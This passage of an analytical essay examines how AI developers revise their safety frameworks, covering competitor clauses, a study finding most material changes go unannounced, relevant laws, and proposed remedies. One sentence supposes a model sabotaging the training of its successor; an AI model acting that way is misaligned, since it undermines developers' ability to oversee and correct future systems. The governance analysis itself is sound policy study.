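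Anthropic's policy has clauses that work in both directions. Besides promising to delay in two situations, Anthropic says in Appendix A that it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

Another procedure applies if Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Its Risk Report then needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. METR suggested a stricter rule in 2023, under which a company could continue only after exhausting other ways to prevent the danger, whereas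 Anthropic only has to describe what it tried.

These clauses are easiest to justify for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a filter on Anthropic's model annoys its customers and protects hardly anyone. Under a fixed rule, Anthropic would then lose customers and influence to the careless company. Mowshowitz adds that a developer whose commitment depends on others should say so clearly at the start, because this gives the others more reason to join.

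However, every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each have a model that would help an attacker equally well. Removing any one model would barely reduce the danger, so each company can truthfully report that its own contribution is close to zero, even though the five models together create all of the danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standard, it also lowers the baseline for the others. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the careless rival slows this process, but a company can meet it by being only slightly better than the worst one.

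The argument is also much weaker for misaligned models. If Anthropic's model sabotages the training of its successor, the harm is just as great even if a competitor's model might do the same. A developer could therefore limit its competitor clause to misuse and keep its rules on misalignment unchanged.

These clauses also tend to loosen requirements more easily than they tighten them. One careless public release by a rival may be enough for a company to lower its requirements. But to be sure it should raise them, Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with a similar model, including their private models and safeguards. For this reason, Karnofsky expects both the benefits and the drawbacks of Anthropic's clauses to be fairly small. An expiry date would be a sensible addition. A company that loosens a requirement because of a rival would then have to restore it after, say, 90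 days unless the rival is still careless.

### How much change developers announce

Most arguments about revisions concern a few famous cases. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) measured how often developers tell readers what they have changed. It covers the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, seven of which had at least two labelled versions to compare.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what had to happen as a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about it.

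Under the strict standard, developers have to identify both the change and its direction. They failed to do so for 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. Under the lenient standard, they only have to mention the kind of commitment that changed, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become "less prescriptive". They still left out 118 changes, or 30%. Both figures come from the eight pairs with some account of the changes. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no accounts.

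| Revision | Material changes | Not identified, strict | Not identified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
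| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic's row is surprising because the company explained its rewrite at great length, yet did about as well as the average. It gave detailed reasons for giving up unilateral commitments but never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of its third version could mislead a reader. The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it removed the example of a twofold acceleration from its threshold for AI research.

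Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%. More worryingly, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings under the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The study has serious limits. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the checks on it, and no person other than Zhu coded anything independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic makes those models and is one of the companies under study, though the results don't show its revisions to be especially good. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether an account had fully announced the change or only hinted at it, and the strict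 figure depends on that distinction. On a sample of 50 commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the codes of two other Claude models, against 58% under Zhu's.

The result also depends on how finely Zhu divides the documents. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments reduces the strict figure to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. Without a comparison to other industries, nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu also cautions that an unannounced change was not necessarily concealed. The people who write a changelog may list only the changes they had in mind.

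### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the law doesn't define a material modification. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework has changed.

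Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a developer changed its framework, but a developer can write a good one without listing the commitments it gave up. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the Californian law took effect, and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but they give no sign that it helped.

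The law may also apply to a different document from the one people argue about. Anthropic handles its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a change to its scaling policy may not require a legal justification. The compliance framework has an itemised changelog describing four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

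### Four remedies, tested on real revisions

**An itemised list.** Zhu proposes that developers list every material change together with its direction. For version 3.0, part of the list might have looked like this:

| Before | After | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if required safeguards are not ready | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Looser | Pausing alone could put less careful developers in front |
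| Future security against state-backed theft | Recommendation for the whole industry | Looser | One company may be unable to achieve it |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons covered | Not covered | Looser | None |
| List of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No list | Looser | None |
| No regular report on overall risk | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Tighter | An earlier report on safeguards proved useful |

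The changes in the two rows without a reason might both be sensible, but with a list like this, somebody would have had to defend them. Making the list takes very little extra work, because the people rewriting a policy have to go through the old one anyway.

A marked-up copy of the text does part of this job automatically, and Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. Zhu checked the copy for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries did not identify two of them. But a marked-up copy doesn't separate important changes from corrections of style, and for a complete rewrite like version 3.0, nearly every line would be marked. Both methods make a bad revision easier to notice but don't improve it.

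**Criteria fixed beforehand.** When a developer writes a rule, it could also decide what evidence would justify loosening it. For a biology filter, this might be a trial in which novices with the unfiltered model do no better than novices without it. The developer could also rule out certain reasons, such as missing its own deadline.

This would have worked well for the insider rule of May 2025. If Anthropic had written down that it would relax the rule only after a new analysis of who might steal a model and why, readers could have asked to see that analysis.

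It works less well for version 3.0. The old policy already allowed loosening if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If that had been the only permitted ground, Anthropic would have had to wait. Karnofsky considered waiting and rejected it, because a last-minute change would teach other companies that they can scrap a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also thought that staff couldn't work properly under two incompatible plans. Fixed criteria prevent opportunistic changes, but they can also prevent a developer from admitting early that a promise won't hold. They therefore need an exception for changes that the developer announces well before it expects to reach the threshold.

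A developer could set a higher bar for loosening its safety commitments than for tightening them. Anthropic applies a mild version of this to its safety roadmap, where it tries not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it, but it has no such rule for the policy itself. A simple rule would be that no loosening can apply to a model already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic could have made both of its spring 2025 changes only for models after Claude Opus 4, which was almost certainly in training by March.

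The rule requires people to agree on what counts as loosening. Zhu's coders mostly agreed, but some changes weaken a commitment in one way and strengthen it in another. Zhu treated those as weakened, and a developer could do the same.

A more serious problem is that companies will write weaker rules if they know they can't easily relax them. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat every loosening as dishonourable. A company can reduce this problem by labelling each new rule as firm or experimental and applying the higher bar only to the firm ones. It would probably label too many as experimental, but readers would at least know which promises not to rely on.

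**Outside approval.** Anthropic's board must approve every change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can go back on it, the company's spokesperson pointed to this process. The process is a real obstacle to changes, and version 3.0 took about a year. But it didn't prevent any of the changes described here, and the Trust can only advise.

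The Trust could have a veto over only those revisions that loosen the standard. It already has to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, so this would be a modest extension of its powers. A veto by someone with no connection to the company would be more convincing, but such people are hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and may become major donors to the organisations best able to judge the company's work. He also doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

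Approval also takes time, and if it takes two months, capability grows about 1.5-fold in the meantime at the rate METR reported in November. Stricter rules should therefore take effect immediately, and only looser ones should wait. If an old rule does harm during the wait, for example by keeping the security team on work that no longer protects anything, the developer could suspend it for up to 30 days. The developer would have to announce the suspension on the first day, and the rule would return automatically if approval hadn't come by then end of the suspension.
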